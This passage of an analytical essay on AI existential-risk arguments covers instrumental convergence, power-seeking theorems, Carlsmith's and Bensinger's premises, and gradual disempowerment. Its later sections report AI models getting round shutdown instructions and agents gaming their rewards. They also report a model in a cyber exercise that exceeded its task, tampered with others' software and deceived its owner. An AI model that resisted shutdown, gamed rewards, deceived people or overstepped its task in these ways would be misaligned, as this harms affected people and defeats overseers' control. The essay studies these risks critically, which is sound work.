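Her other main doubt was about how wrong a machine's goals have to be for the result to be catastrophic. People's values differ, but most people don't think a future shaped by somebody else's values is as bad as an empty universe. AI that learns from human examples might end up within the range of human values. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, since leaving out a single component such as boredom could ruin the future. Grace replied that a face without a nose also looks terrible, but AI systems trained on photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. She made an exception for a system that only pretends to have learned the intended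 goal, because its real goal could be almost anything.

### Does a sceptical insider restate the case better?

Grace devotes a whole step to goals and supports it with instrumental convergence. Several outsiders had left these points out. Cegłowski's six premises contain nothing about dangerous goals, and Müller and Cannon's two contain nothing about why a machine would seek resources.

But she took the argument from "countless conversations" and various reading, so there is no single text to compare it with. Proponents could still judge whether it sounds like their own view, as in Caplan's ideological Turing test.

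She also made the argument easier to attack by claiming that *any given* superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed, which is false if most of them resemble the household robot. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a later page that presents a strong form of the same argument, requires only that *at least some* superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. That could be true even if most businesses chose less goal-directed systems. Carlsmith's power-seeking premise is also about "some" systems, and he had already given a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build systems that plan and understand power.

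Bensinger, a proponent, credited the AI Impacts version to Grace and listed it among the structured arguments that readers might start from. It adds the assumption that nobody makes a special effort to reduce the risk, so its conclusion describes what is likely without such an effort. The page calls the argument "suggestive but not watertight" and notes that it seems to apply equally to corporations. Large companies can also outperform any individual and pursue goals that most people don't share, so a defender has to explain why companies haven't taken over.

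### Chalmers asks for premises and a conclusion

In 2023 Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical source for the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will ruin everything, preferably "laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". He had set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in this form in 2010. Yudkowsky pointed to lists of relevant considerations, and Chalmers replied that he could see many of those but "no clear central chain of reasoning". Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, thought the two partly talked past each other.

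Erhardt gave his own argument. He claimed that most possible goals are hostile to human values because different goals compete for limited resources, so an unreliable way of choosing a goal will most likely produce a hostile one. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system to improve its score. Erhardt considered this an unreliable way to give an AI a goal, and concluded that developers will most likely create a hostile AI.

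Garfinkel's objection about aeroplane windows applies to this version almost exactly as he stated it. A process can be unreliable without being random. An archer who usually misses the bullseye may still hit the target every time, even though the target covers only a small part of the field. Erhardt therefore also needs the claim that gradient descent misses by a wide margin. He tries to support this by comparing it with evolution, which gave people many desires other than having as many descendants as possible.

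Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, answered Chalmers with five premises. They concern "STEM-level AGI", which has the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. **Instrumental pressure:** by default, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
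2. **Value loading:** by default, they won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. **High early capabilities:** by default, developers will make early systems capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone if they want to.
4. **Conditional ruin:** if these defaults hold and there are very likely to be no breakthroughs first, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.
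5. **Inadequacy:** there will very likely be no breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination before someone invents STEM-level AGI.

Bensinger usually used "early" to mean within five years of the invention. He concluded that such systems will very likely kill everyone, a far stronger claim than Carlsmith's. Someone could reject it as overconfident and still accept Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

Bensinger's argument doesn't depend on a singleton, although he lists a decisive strategic advantage among his reasons for expecting early systems to be highly capable. He expected at least one early system to be able to gain such an advantage, and thought that if none could, several would cooperate against people. Christiano's argument that new technology spreads before one group can exploit it does little to weaken this case, because Bensinger also expected the technology to spread and thought that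 incautious developers would then have access to it.

Bensinger distinguished giving a machine all of humanity's core values, which he thought would be practically impossible at first, from giving it goals just good enough to prevent a disaster. The argument only requires that developers fail at the easier task. This partly answers Grace, who had objected that proving perfect alignment impossible doesn't prove doom. But her evidence that machines learn human-like patterns quite accurately still counts against the claim that developers will fail at the easier task.

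The inadequacy premise is stronger than the argument requires, as Bensinger acknowledged. Researchers might make a real breakthrough that wasn't enough to save anyone, which would refute the premise without making people much safer. A critic who refutes the premise should therefore check whether the argument works with a weaker one before rejecting it.

One objection to Conditional ruin is that three "strong defaults" may not add up to "very likely". If each default has an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, all three hold only 51% of the time. For the conclusion to be 90% likely, each default would need about a 97% chance, even if nothing else could go wrong with the argument. Bensinger said he could define "strong default" as strong enough to make the inference work. That protects the inference but makes the three premises harder to defend.

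### Whether a numbered argument is a fair target

Bensinger warned readers that people who expect ruin do so because of many lines of evidence, not "a crisp deductive argument", and that they differ in which considerations influenced them most. He called his version of the argument artificial and said that his colleagues at MIRI might not endorse it, so it is unclear what refuting it would achieve.

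If beliefs rest on evidence in this way, refuting one line of it should usually make someone less confident without changing their mind completely. Someone might start with odds of 1 to 10 on a disaster and find five independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds, raising them to 32 to 10, or about 76%. If one piece turns out to be worthless, the odds fall to 16 to 10, or about 62%. But if all five instead depend on a single assumption that a critic refutes, the odds return to 1 to 10, or about 9%. We can't tell which situation we are in just from hearing that the case has "many lines of evidence". Proponents would have to say what the lines are and how far each depends on the others.

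Critics can fairly target any claim that the conclusion entails, whatever evidence anyone has. For example, AI can't be very likely to kill everyone unless it is very likely to be able to. A critic who shows that AI probably couldn't kill everyone has therefore answered every argument for that conclusion, including unwritten ones.

Carlsmith made a similar distinction in 2021, in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He thought his power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe premises would be true in almost any scenario he worried about. The incentives premise could be false, since somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. An objection to the disempowerment premise therefore applies much better to other arguments for existential risk than an objection to the incentives premise does. It also applies to Bensinger's argument, because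 killing everyone would disempower them.

Numbering the premises also helped Bensinger's critics say exactly what they disagreed with, which Ben Goertzel had been unable to do with Yudkowsky's earlier writings. One reader accepted that an AGI might be indifferent to people but objected that it would have no reason to kill them until it could run the world without human industry. Another accepted that thinking speeds up technology but denied that it could replace physical experiments. A third asked which humans the machine had to match, and Bensinger suggested perhaps the top 5% of Americans with science or engineering doctorates.

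### Does multiplying many steps make the risk look too small?

Bensinger had been one of the first to object to Carlsmith's 5%. In the comments on the draft, he pointed out that it implied 95% confidence that no such catastrophe would happen by 2070, which seemed to him far too confident. He suspected a mistake in the method, possibly the "multiple-stage fallacy".

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, took his main example from politics. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky identified three mistakes that people make with this method:

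- They don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. If Trump had already won four times, Silver's picture of the race must have been wrong in ways that also affected the fifth.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid probabilities close to 100%, so a longer list nearly always produces a smaller answer.

Carlsmith had discussed all three problems in the report. He made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, though he admitted that it is hard to fully imagine what one would believe if those premises came true. He described the product as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and told Bensinger that he didn't think the missing scenarios made up more than about half of the risk. Taken literally, that could raise his estimate from 5% to as much as 10%. To see whether the number of steps mattered,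 he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. He conceded that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

He also defended the method on the grounds that stating an argument in one or two premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that many famous arguments have several steps even if the steps aren't numbered. His example was *Superintelligence*, which he summarized in a sentence: superintelligence will come eventually, a fast takeoff is plausible and would probably produce a decisive strategic advantage, alignment will be tricky, and misaligned systems will seek power, so doom is plausible. This is another reconstruction of Bostrom, and it makes a fast takeoff one of the steps, whereas Bostrom used it as a reason to expect a singleton.

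Carlsmith predicted that people who disagreed with his total would disagree about the premises. Nate Soares's figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* support this. Soares called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but thought the risk was far higher. He also worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and thought that it was survival that required many things to go right. For premises much like those in Carlsmith's shorter version, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, or about 77% in total. Most of the difference comes from the last step, that dangerous systems, once deployed, will cause an existential catastrophe. If Soares had used Carlsmith's 20% there, his total would have been about 16%. The two used nearly the same steps, so the number of steps can't explain why Soares's total is 17 times Carlsmith's.

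Splitting up a forecast can also make a disaster look too likely. Max Harms of MIRI gave the example of asking whether humanity will survive superintelligence in each year of the next century. A 99% chance of surviving any given year sounds safe, but it leaves a 63% chance of extinction by the end. Harms was criticizing a blogger who had multiplied five stages to get a 2.6% risk, and he complained that people tend to choose a modest-sounding figure for each stage without asking what it implies. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the same problem in lists of alternative routes to an outcome. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give a total of 18%, but rounding each up to 5% raises the total to 40%.

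People who defend breaking forecasts into steps mostly appeal to experience. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) responded to Yudkowsky, who had used one of Kaufman's posts as an "egregious" example. Kaufman pointed out that he had made his probabilities conditional, and that businesses routinely use this method to predict how many people will complete a process with several stages. He considered the results imperfect but much better than guessing the total directly. A forecaster who commented on Carlsmith's draft agreed that good forecasters often do this, though the longest chain they could remember using had four steps. In these examples, forecasters can base their estimates on past data. A shop, for instance, can count how many of last month's visitors put something in their basket and how many of those paid. Carlsmith had no comparable record of humanity losing control to AI.

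A single total also doesn't show how uncertain each step is. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, built a similar model with an average risk of 1.6% and argued that averages can mislead here. If two steps each have either a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, and we have no idea which, the average risk is 25%. But in three of the four possible combinations the real figure is below 10%, and in the other it is 81%. Carlsmith reported in 2021 that his own total ranged from about 0.1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for each premise, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

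People still misread premises that are written out, but the misreadings are easier to correct. In a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky criticized Carlsmith for giving only an 80% chance that "anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Carlsmith's 80% was for *strong incentives* to build APS systems, which must make plans, understand power, and excel at tasks that bring it. Other readers, including one who also thought Carlsmith's overall estimate was too low, quoted the premise to Yudkowsky, who accepted the correction.

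## 2021 to 2026: objections to instrumental convergence

Carlsmith and Bostrom expect different catastrophes, but both rely on instrumental convergence to explain why an AI system would take power from people. Critics rarely deny that money, computers and staying switched on would help a machine achieve many goals, but they doubt that machines will therefore seek these things, or seek enough of them to endanger everyone. In 2021 AI researchers published a theorem about power-seeking, and several philosophers have since examined how much it proves.

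### Three claims under one name

David Thorstad, who had earlier argued against rapid self-improvement, distinguished three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Slightly shortened, they are:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
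- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He does want his salary, so he pursues money to some degree. But very few people who want a salary also want permanent control over humanity. Evidence for one of the three claims may therefore not be evidence for the next.

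Bostrom conflated Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. In his formal statement, he infers that because some subgoals help with a wide range of final goals, they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Just before this, he had written "almost any" instead of "many". He also warned that convergent reasons don't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, since the agent may find ways to gain power that would never occur to us.

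Later authors often define convergence as Goal Realization and treat the behaviour as a consequence. Bales and colleagues define it as the claim that systems with a wide variety of final goals would find it useful to acquire resources, improve themselves and resist shutdown, and then say we might expect advanced systems to pursue these things. Thorstad quotes similar definitions from Leonard Dung, in a 2024 paper on how AI might disempower people, and from Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, in a paper on deceit and misalignment. The table compares these definitions with what each argument seems to need.

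| Author | Definition of convergence | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Bostrom** | Useful for a wide range of goals, so many agents will probably pursue it | The first superintelligence would pursue unlimited resources under many of the goals it might have |
| **Bales and colleagues** | Useful for a wide variety of goals | Some very capable systems would seek power on a large scale |
| **Dung** | Useful for a wide range of goals and situations | Misaligned systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity |
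| **Ngo and Bales** | Useful for almost any goal | The same as Dung |

All four need a claim about how much power AI systems would seek, and none of the definitions contains one. Bostrom can supply one most easily. Thorstad doesn't rob banks because he has several goals that limit one another, but a machine whose only final goal is to calculate pi has no reason not to acquire more computers except the cost of getting them. If that cost is low enough, Goal Realization leads almost directly to Goal Pursuit.

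In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that even if survival would help with one of an agent's goals, it might not help with all of them taken together, since another goal might be to respect what people want. Bostrom could reply that simple goals are easier to build into a machine. That reply is less convincing for systems that learn from huge amounts of human writing, because it isn't obvious that such a system has a single simple goal, or any fixed final goal.

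Convergence can also fail for one subgoal and hold for the rest. Bales and colleagues report an argument by Salib that a machine might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. If Salib is right, an intelligence explosion is less likely. Chalmers's conclusion would still hold, since he had allowed for machines that decide not to build successors. But a machine that refuses to improve itself might still resist being switched off.

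### A theorem about keeping options open

The AI researcher Alexander Turner and four colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically in 2021. Thorstad treats their theorem as representative of several later ones.

Suppose an AI system can shut itself down permanently, or stay on and choose one of three tasks: making tea, painting a fence or counting sand. Each of the four outcomes has a different reward from 1 to 4, and the system chooses the one with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and shutdown gets the 4 in only six of them. In the other 18, the system stays on. If there were 99 tasks instead of three, shutdown would have the highest reward in only 1% of the assignments. The system doesn't need to value its own survival to stay on, because it has to stay on to do the task with the highest reward.

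The theorem generalizes this to cases where one action's possible futures include a copy of every future another action would allow, perhaps under different labels, and neither set of futures is reachable in any other way. For any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states favour the action with more options as favour the other. This holds however much the system discounts later rewards.

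Turner and colleagues also defined the power of a position mathematically, roughly as the best result an agent could achieve from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. In the example, the average reward for shutdown is 2.5. If the system stays on, the best available reward is 4 in 18 of the 24 cases and 3 in the other six, which averages 3.75. Staying on therefore gives the system more power in this sense.

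They concluded that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown and would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents who care nearly as much about the distant future as about the present would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Only this conjecture comes close to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

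### What counting goals leaves out

Thorstad made three objections to the theorem. The first is that resisting shutdown is different from trying to disempower people. The second is that someone worried about AI might use the theorem to answer the suggestion that we could simply switch off a dangerous system, but that answer assumes the system is dangerous. The third is that power in Turner's sense is just the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even a machine whose goal is to save the whales or help people has more power while it is running.

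His next objection replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, an invented place called Dreamland. Suppose the system in the example above could, instead of shutting down, enter a permanent dream and count one of nine kinds of animal. That gives nine outcomes inside the dream and three outside it, so if all the rewards differ, a dream outcome is best in 75% of the assignments. The same reasoning that made shutdown look unlikely would now imply that most systems would choose to count animals forever, and that developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

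The natural reply is that a sophisticated system would see counting sheep and counting goats as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but points out that it gives up the method of counting. If we have to know what a system cares about before we can count the different outcomes, we can't use the count to predict what the system will do.

The third objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives us someone who robs old ladies, but that doesn't mean Thorstad was lucky not to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more shuffled versions in which he does something terrible, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. Garfinkel makes the same point about design with his example of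 the aeroplane windows.

A defender of the theorem could answer that we know much less about what training does to an AI system than about how Thorstad grew up. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar therefore added training to the model. They assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives the best possible performance in its training situations. Good performance in training does not limit how the system values new situations, so they could construct new situations in which it would very probably avoid shutdown.

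Thorstad found Krakovna and Kramar's assumption of equal likelihood implausible. He imagined coming across an unattended albino snake, which he had never seen before. He said he wouldn't steal it, because he has learned that stealing is wrong, and that applies to unfamiliar snakes too. Under the assumption, a system that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely to value stealing the albino snake as leaving it alone. Thorstad cited evidence that current models learn general features of situations and often apply them correctly to new cases.

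He is probably right about the assumption, but rejecting it leaves open what systems do learn. Some apply their training badly. In one experiment he describes, an agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems grow more capable and see more kinds of situations. The theorems can't show whether that trend will continue, because they don't model how a system comes to value one thing more than another.

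### What random agents would choose

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also asked what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He concluded that some goals are convergent but power isn't one of them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a form of convergence, summarizes his result as showing that random desires bias an agent towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. It replies that the direction of an AI system's incentive can follow from what the system needs in order to persist, without any assumption about how likely each goal is. But it concedes to Gallow that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction", because it doesn't establish the incentive's size.

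One of the biases Gallow describes is towards keeping options open. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that this bias may not lead a machine to disempower people, because disempowering them could also close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. For example, a machine that had wiped out humanity couldn't later decide to trade with people.

Bales and colleagues noted that Gallow's negative results depend on drawing desires at random from all possible desires, which is not how developers build AI. This weakens arguments on both sides. If developers' choices and training data strongly shape the goals of AI systems, it matters whether power would help with the goals those systems end up with, and it matters little whether power would help with most possible goals.

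In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tried to state precisely what is true about random goals. He considered an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. He generated the agent's final goals at random under three conditions: no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, no pattern of preferences is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

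He then distinguished three strengths of convergence, which differ from Thorstad's three claims. Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1.

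The result depends on what "more power" means. If one position offers everything the other does and something extra, convergence is strict, since a random agent might want the extra and loses nothing by having it available. If a position improves the agent's chances of getting any outcome it might want, convergence is absolute, and the agent would accept at least a small risk to reach that position. More money or computing power might improve its chances in roughly this way. Tarsney thought his results also gave some support to the idea that survival is convergent, because an agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing, which is the only option it would have had if it were gone.

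In practice, however, gaining some options usually means losing others. Suppose an agent can choose between two positions, and there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. In the second, it can favour any one outcome, giving that outcome a one-half chance and each of the others one-sixth. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally would choose the first position, which guarantees a good result, because the second leaves at least a one-sixth chance of the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome would choose the second, which gives it a one-half chance of that outcome instead of one-third.

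Neither position is more powerful for both agents. Tarsney used examples like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. Sometimes we need to know something about an agent's goals to tell which choice would give it more of the kind of power it wants.

Absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have every option, including those in the example, so nearly every agent would prefer that position to most others. Tarsney showed that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Agents might take large risks to get it, unless they already expected a very good result without it. But if future AI systems live in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to control everything, convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

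Tarsney's distinction strengthens the link between Bostrom's premises. A singleton has nearly absolute power, so if the first superintelligence has a good chance of becoming one, convergence gives a fairly strong reason to expect it to try. If progress is gradual and several systems keep pace with one another, a singleton is less likely, and so each system has less reason to try to become one. Objections to a sudden jump in capability therefore weaken Bostrom's argument in two places. They weaken Christiano's argument less, since he expected some systems to seek influence because training selects for it, not because they could gain total control.

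Tarsney said he was defending only one premise of the argument for catastrophe. It also depends on the claims that developers can't reliably train away a tendency to seek power, and that a superhuman system with this tendency would be disastrous for people. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagined friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, but would each accept whatever anyone else suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

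He also thought that a precise probability might not matter much to anyone worried about catastrophe. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be enough to worry about, even though it would be a poor basis for predicting what the agent will do.

### Does Carlsmith need a wide range of agents?

Thorstad presented Carlsmith's six premises as a leading version of the argument from power-seeking, and held that the argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a claim about a wide range of intelligent agents. But Carlsmith's power-seeking premise is about only some deployed misaligned systems.

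A critic who showed that most intelligent agents don't seek dangerous amounts of power would refute Catastrophic Goal Pursuit but not Carlsmith's premise. Suppose companies deploy 500 different AI systems, each with an independent 1% chance of seeking power in harmful ways. Almost all of them would be harmless, but the chance that at least one would be harmful is over 99%.

Carlsmith's argument also doesn't require any single system to want control over humanity, because he counts the combined effects of power-seeking. Many AI systems that each took somewhat more money, computing power or influence than people intended might together leave people with very little, just as fishing fleets can empty a sea without any captain wanting it empty. It is doubtful whether modest ambitions could add up to permanent disempowerment, but Thorstad's question about how much power one agent would want doesn't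 settle it.

Even so, the word "some" isn't enough to defend Carlsmith's whole argument. The argument also requires safe systems to be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy, which would be false if 99% of systems were safe. And if one system in 500 tries to take power, people can use the other 499 to help stop it, so disempowerment becomes less likely.

Carlsmith seems to need a claim that lies between the two. A substantial share of the systems that developers would want to deploy would have to seek power on a large scale, and developers would have to be unable to tell reliably which ones. This claim is about the systems that training actually produces, so theorems about all possible goals can neither establish nor refute it.

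Another of Thorstad's objections does apply to this claim. He accepts that developers will deploy misaligned systems, since a system that cares slightly too much about green tea is already misaligned. But he argues that disempowerment requires much more serious faults. A system would have to care far too little about what happens to people, or care so much about something else that it would sacrifice them to get it.

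He thought the usual examples fell well short of this. One agent whose reward depended on the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but learned to turn the red brick on its side because its reward depended on the brick's height. These simple systems with badly chosen rewards show that developers can get a goal wrong, but they don't show how wrong the goal of a much more capable system would be.

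### What models answer and what they do

Thorstad used an example from Stuart Russell to support his view that capable systems are less prone to such mistakes. In the example, a superintelligent machine looking for a cure for cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs faster. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours, it answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and not "to create unnecessary harm".

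This is good evidence that the model could recognize a terrible plan when someone described it, but weaker evidence about how a model would behave during a long task, when it has to notice the harm itself and give up something useful to avoid it. Dung had made a similar distinction when he imagined a machine that writes excellent ethics papers but doesn't follow them.

A test in July 2026 showed how much a model's actions can differ from its answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gave models a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and cyber safeguards disabled. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and acted against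 real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to tamper with other people's software and deceive the person responsible for that software. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran simulated versions of the test. The model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5. A developer who judged the model's safety by its answers would have been badly misled, and anyone who relies on GPT-4o's answer about tumours could be too.

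The test also supports Goal Pursuit in a limited way. The model had an ordinary assigned goal and, without anyone asking it to, used deception to try to get access that would help. Proponents of instrumental convergence would expect behaviour like this. But the model took no such actions in 34 of the 43 runs, and nobody observed it seeking lasting control. It may have been following its task too single-mindedly, with no goal beyond finishing it. That could still be dangerous in a more capable system, but it isn't evidence that a wide range of agents would try to disempower humanity.

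It is also unclear what the model believed. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI was not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real. If it really believed that nobody was there, its behaviour was more like robbing a bank in a video game than robbing a real one. But a system that too readily decides that its victims aren't real may be no safer than one that doesn't care about them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

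Results from shutdown tests are also mixed. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

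Thorstad accepts that this shows some resistance to shutdown in some situations. He objects that no catastrophe was at stake, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to carry out the shutdown, or explained why they were being replaced, the resistance disappeared. These are good reasons not to infer a stubborn drive to survive. They are weaker reasons to reject the claim Carlsmith needs, because an unusual model that resists a clear instruction would count as one of his "some" if somebody deployed it.

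### If only the weak claim holds

Even if power would help with many goals, as Goal Realization states, we may have no general reason to think that most intelligent agents would seek dangerous amounts of it. That would not affect Chalmers's argument or Müller and Cannon's two-premise version, because neither has convergence as a premise. Christiano's first scenario would also remain possible, since people can lose control to systems that pursue badly chosen measures even if none of those systems seeks power. His second scenario needs some systems to seek influence, but he explains this by what training rewards, so the scenario depends on whether that explanation is correct.

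Betz's reconstruction fails because its premise about resources applies to all superintelligent systems. Bensinger's argument loses support for its claim that, by default, a capable system that doesn't value human survival would want to kill everyone. Such a system might have other goals that restrain it, such as obeying its developers, and Bensinger would have to argue that such goals are unlikely or too weak.

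Bostrom can still claim that a superintelligence *could* have a reason to kill everyone, since a machine with one simple and unlimited goal might find people's resources useful and have nothing to hold it back. To claim that it could *easily* have such a reason, he would have to show that developers are fairly likely to build such a machine. Carlsmith's premises could all still be true, but he could no longer support them by pointing out how useful power is. He would need evidence about how often training produces systems that seek power on a large scale and how often developers fail to notice. Tests so far provide only a little evidence about either.

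## 2023 to 2026: versions that do not depend on a rogue superintelligence

Evidence about how often AI systems seek power matters less if people could lose control of their future to systems that follow their instructions. Several authors have recently argued that this could happen, or that obedient systems could be as dangerous as rogue ones. Many older objections do not apply to these arguments, but some new ones do.

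### Many small harms and a collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished two hypotheses in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. On the *decisive* hypothesis, a sudden event kills everyone or does irreparable damage, as when Bostrom's machine takes over the world. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller harms gradually weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compared this to climate change, where each emission makes almost no difference but the total could be disastrous.

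Her main illustration is a story set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into networked household appliances, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust what they read, which makes it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

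None of the AI systems in this story has to be superintelligent or seek power. A critic could refute orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the singleton hypothesis without making the story any less likely.

Kasirzadeh's account of the older view is less accurate where she cites Carlsmith for the idea that extremely powerful AI would trigger a sudden, decisive catastrophe. Carlsmith didn't consider a sudden takeoff essential, so objections to suddenness weaken his argument less than her readers might think.

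She considered the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replied that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Thorstad's point that it is very hard to kill everyone is therefore a bigger problem for her argument than for Bostrom's, because only his scenario includes a superintelligence that would still be there to prevent survivors from recovering.

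She also considered the objection that nobody could predict how so many harms would interact. She answered that the real world is complicated, so we need better monitoring and simulations. That is a sensible research plan, but it isn't an estimate of how likely the collapse is.

If Kasirzadeh is right, the Distraction Argument is much weaker, because reducing fraud and surveillance today would also reduce existential risk. Some competition for attention would remain. She recommended centralized control of advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe and a network of specialized regulators to watch for accumulating harm, and a government with a limited budget might have to choose between them.

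### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a future in which society could keep running smoothly without serving people's interests. They observed that economies, cultures and states now serve those interests fairly well, partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. They gave more weight to a less visible reason, which is that these systems can't run without people.

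Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Labour has received around 60% of American GDP for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, people will have less to spend, and so companies will have less reason to make what people want.

Culture depends on people too. An ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies can become. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and spread them to one another.

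Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues pointed to states that get their revenue from oil and can more easily ignore their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police might need its citizens even less.

People could reach this point through choices that each made sense at the time, even if every AI system involved did exactly what its owner asked. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defences may fall behind its rivals.

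Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have little influence over what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities. The early stages might look like success. In a simplified model the paper presents, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks, so rising wages wouldn't show that the argument is wrong.

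One reply is that economies, cultures and states could keep each other in check. For example, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answered that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, which is a good reason to doubt that redistribution would be enough. But pensioners also depend heavily on the state, and they still have considerable political power because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could respond that pensioners live in states that still need workers.

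This version requires AI to become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything that gives people influence, and competition to be strong enough to overcome people's wish to stay in charge. Evidence against either requirement would seriously weaken the argument. It doesn't require a singleton, a sudden jump in capability or any machine that seeks power.

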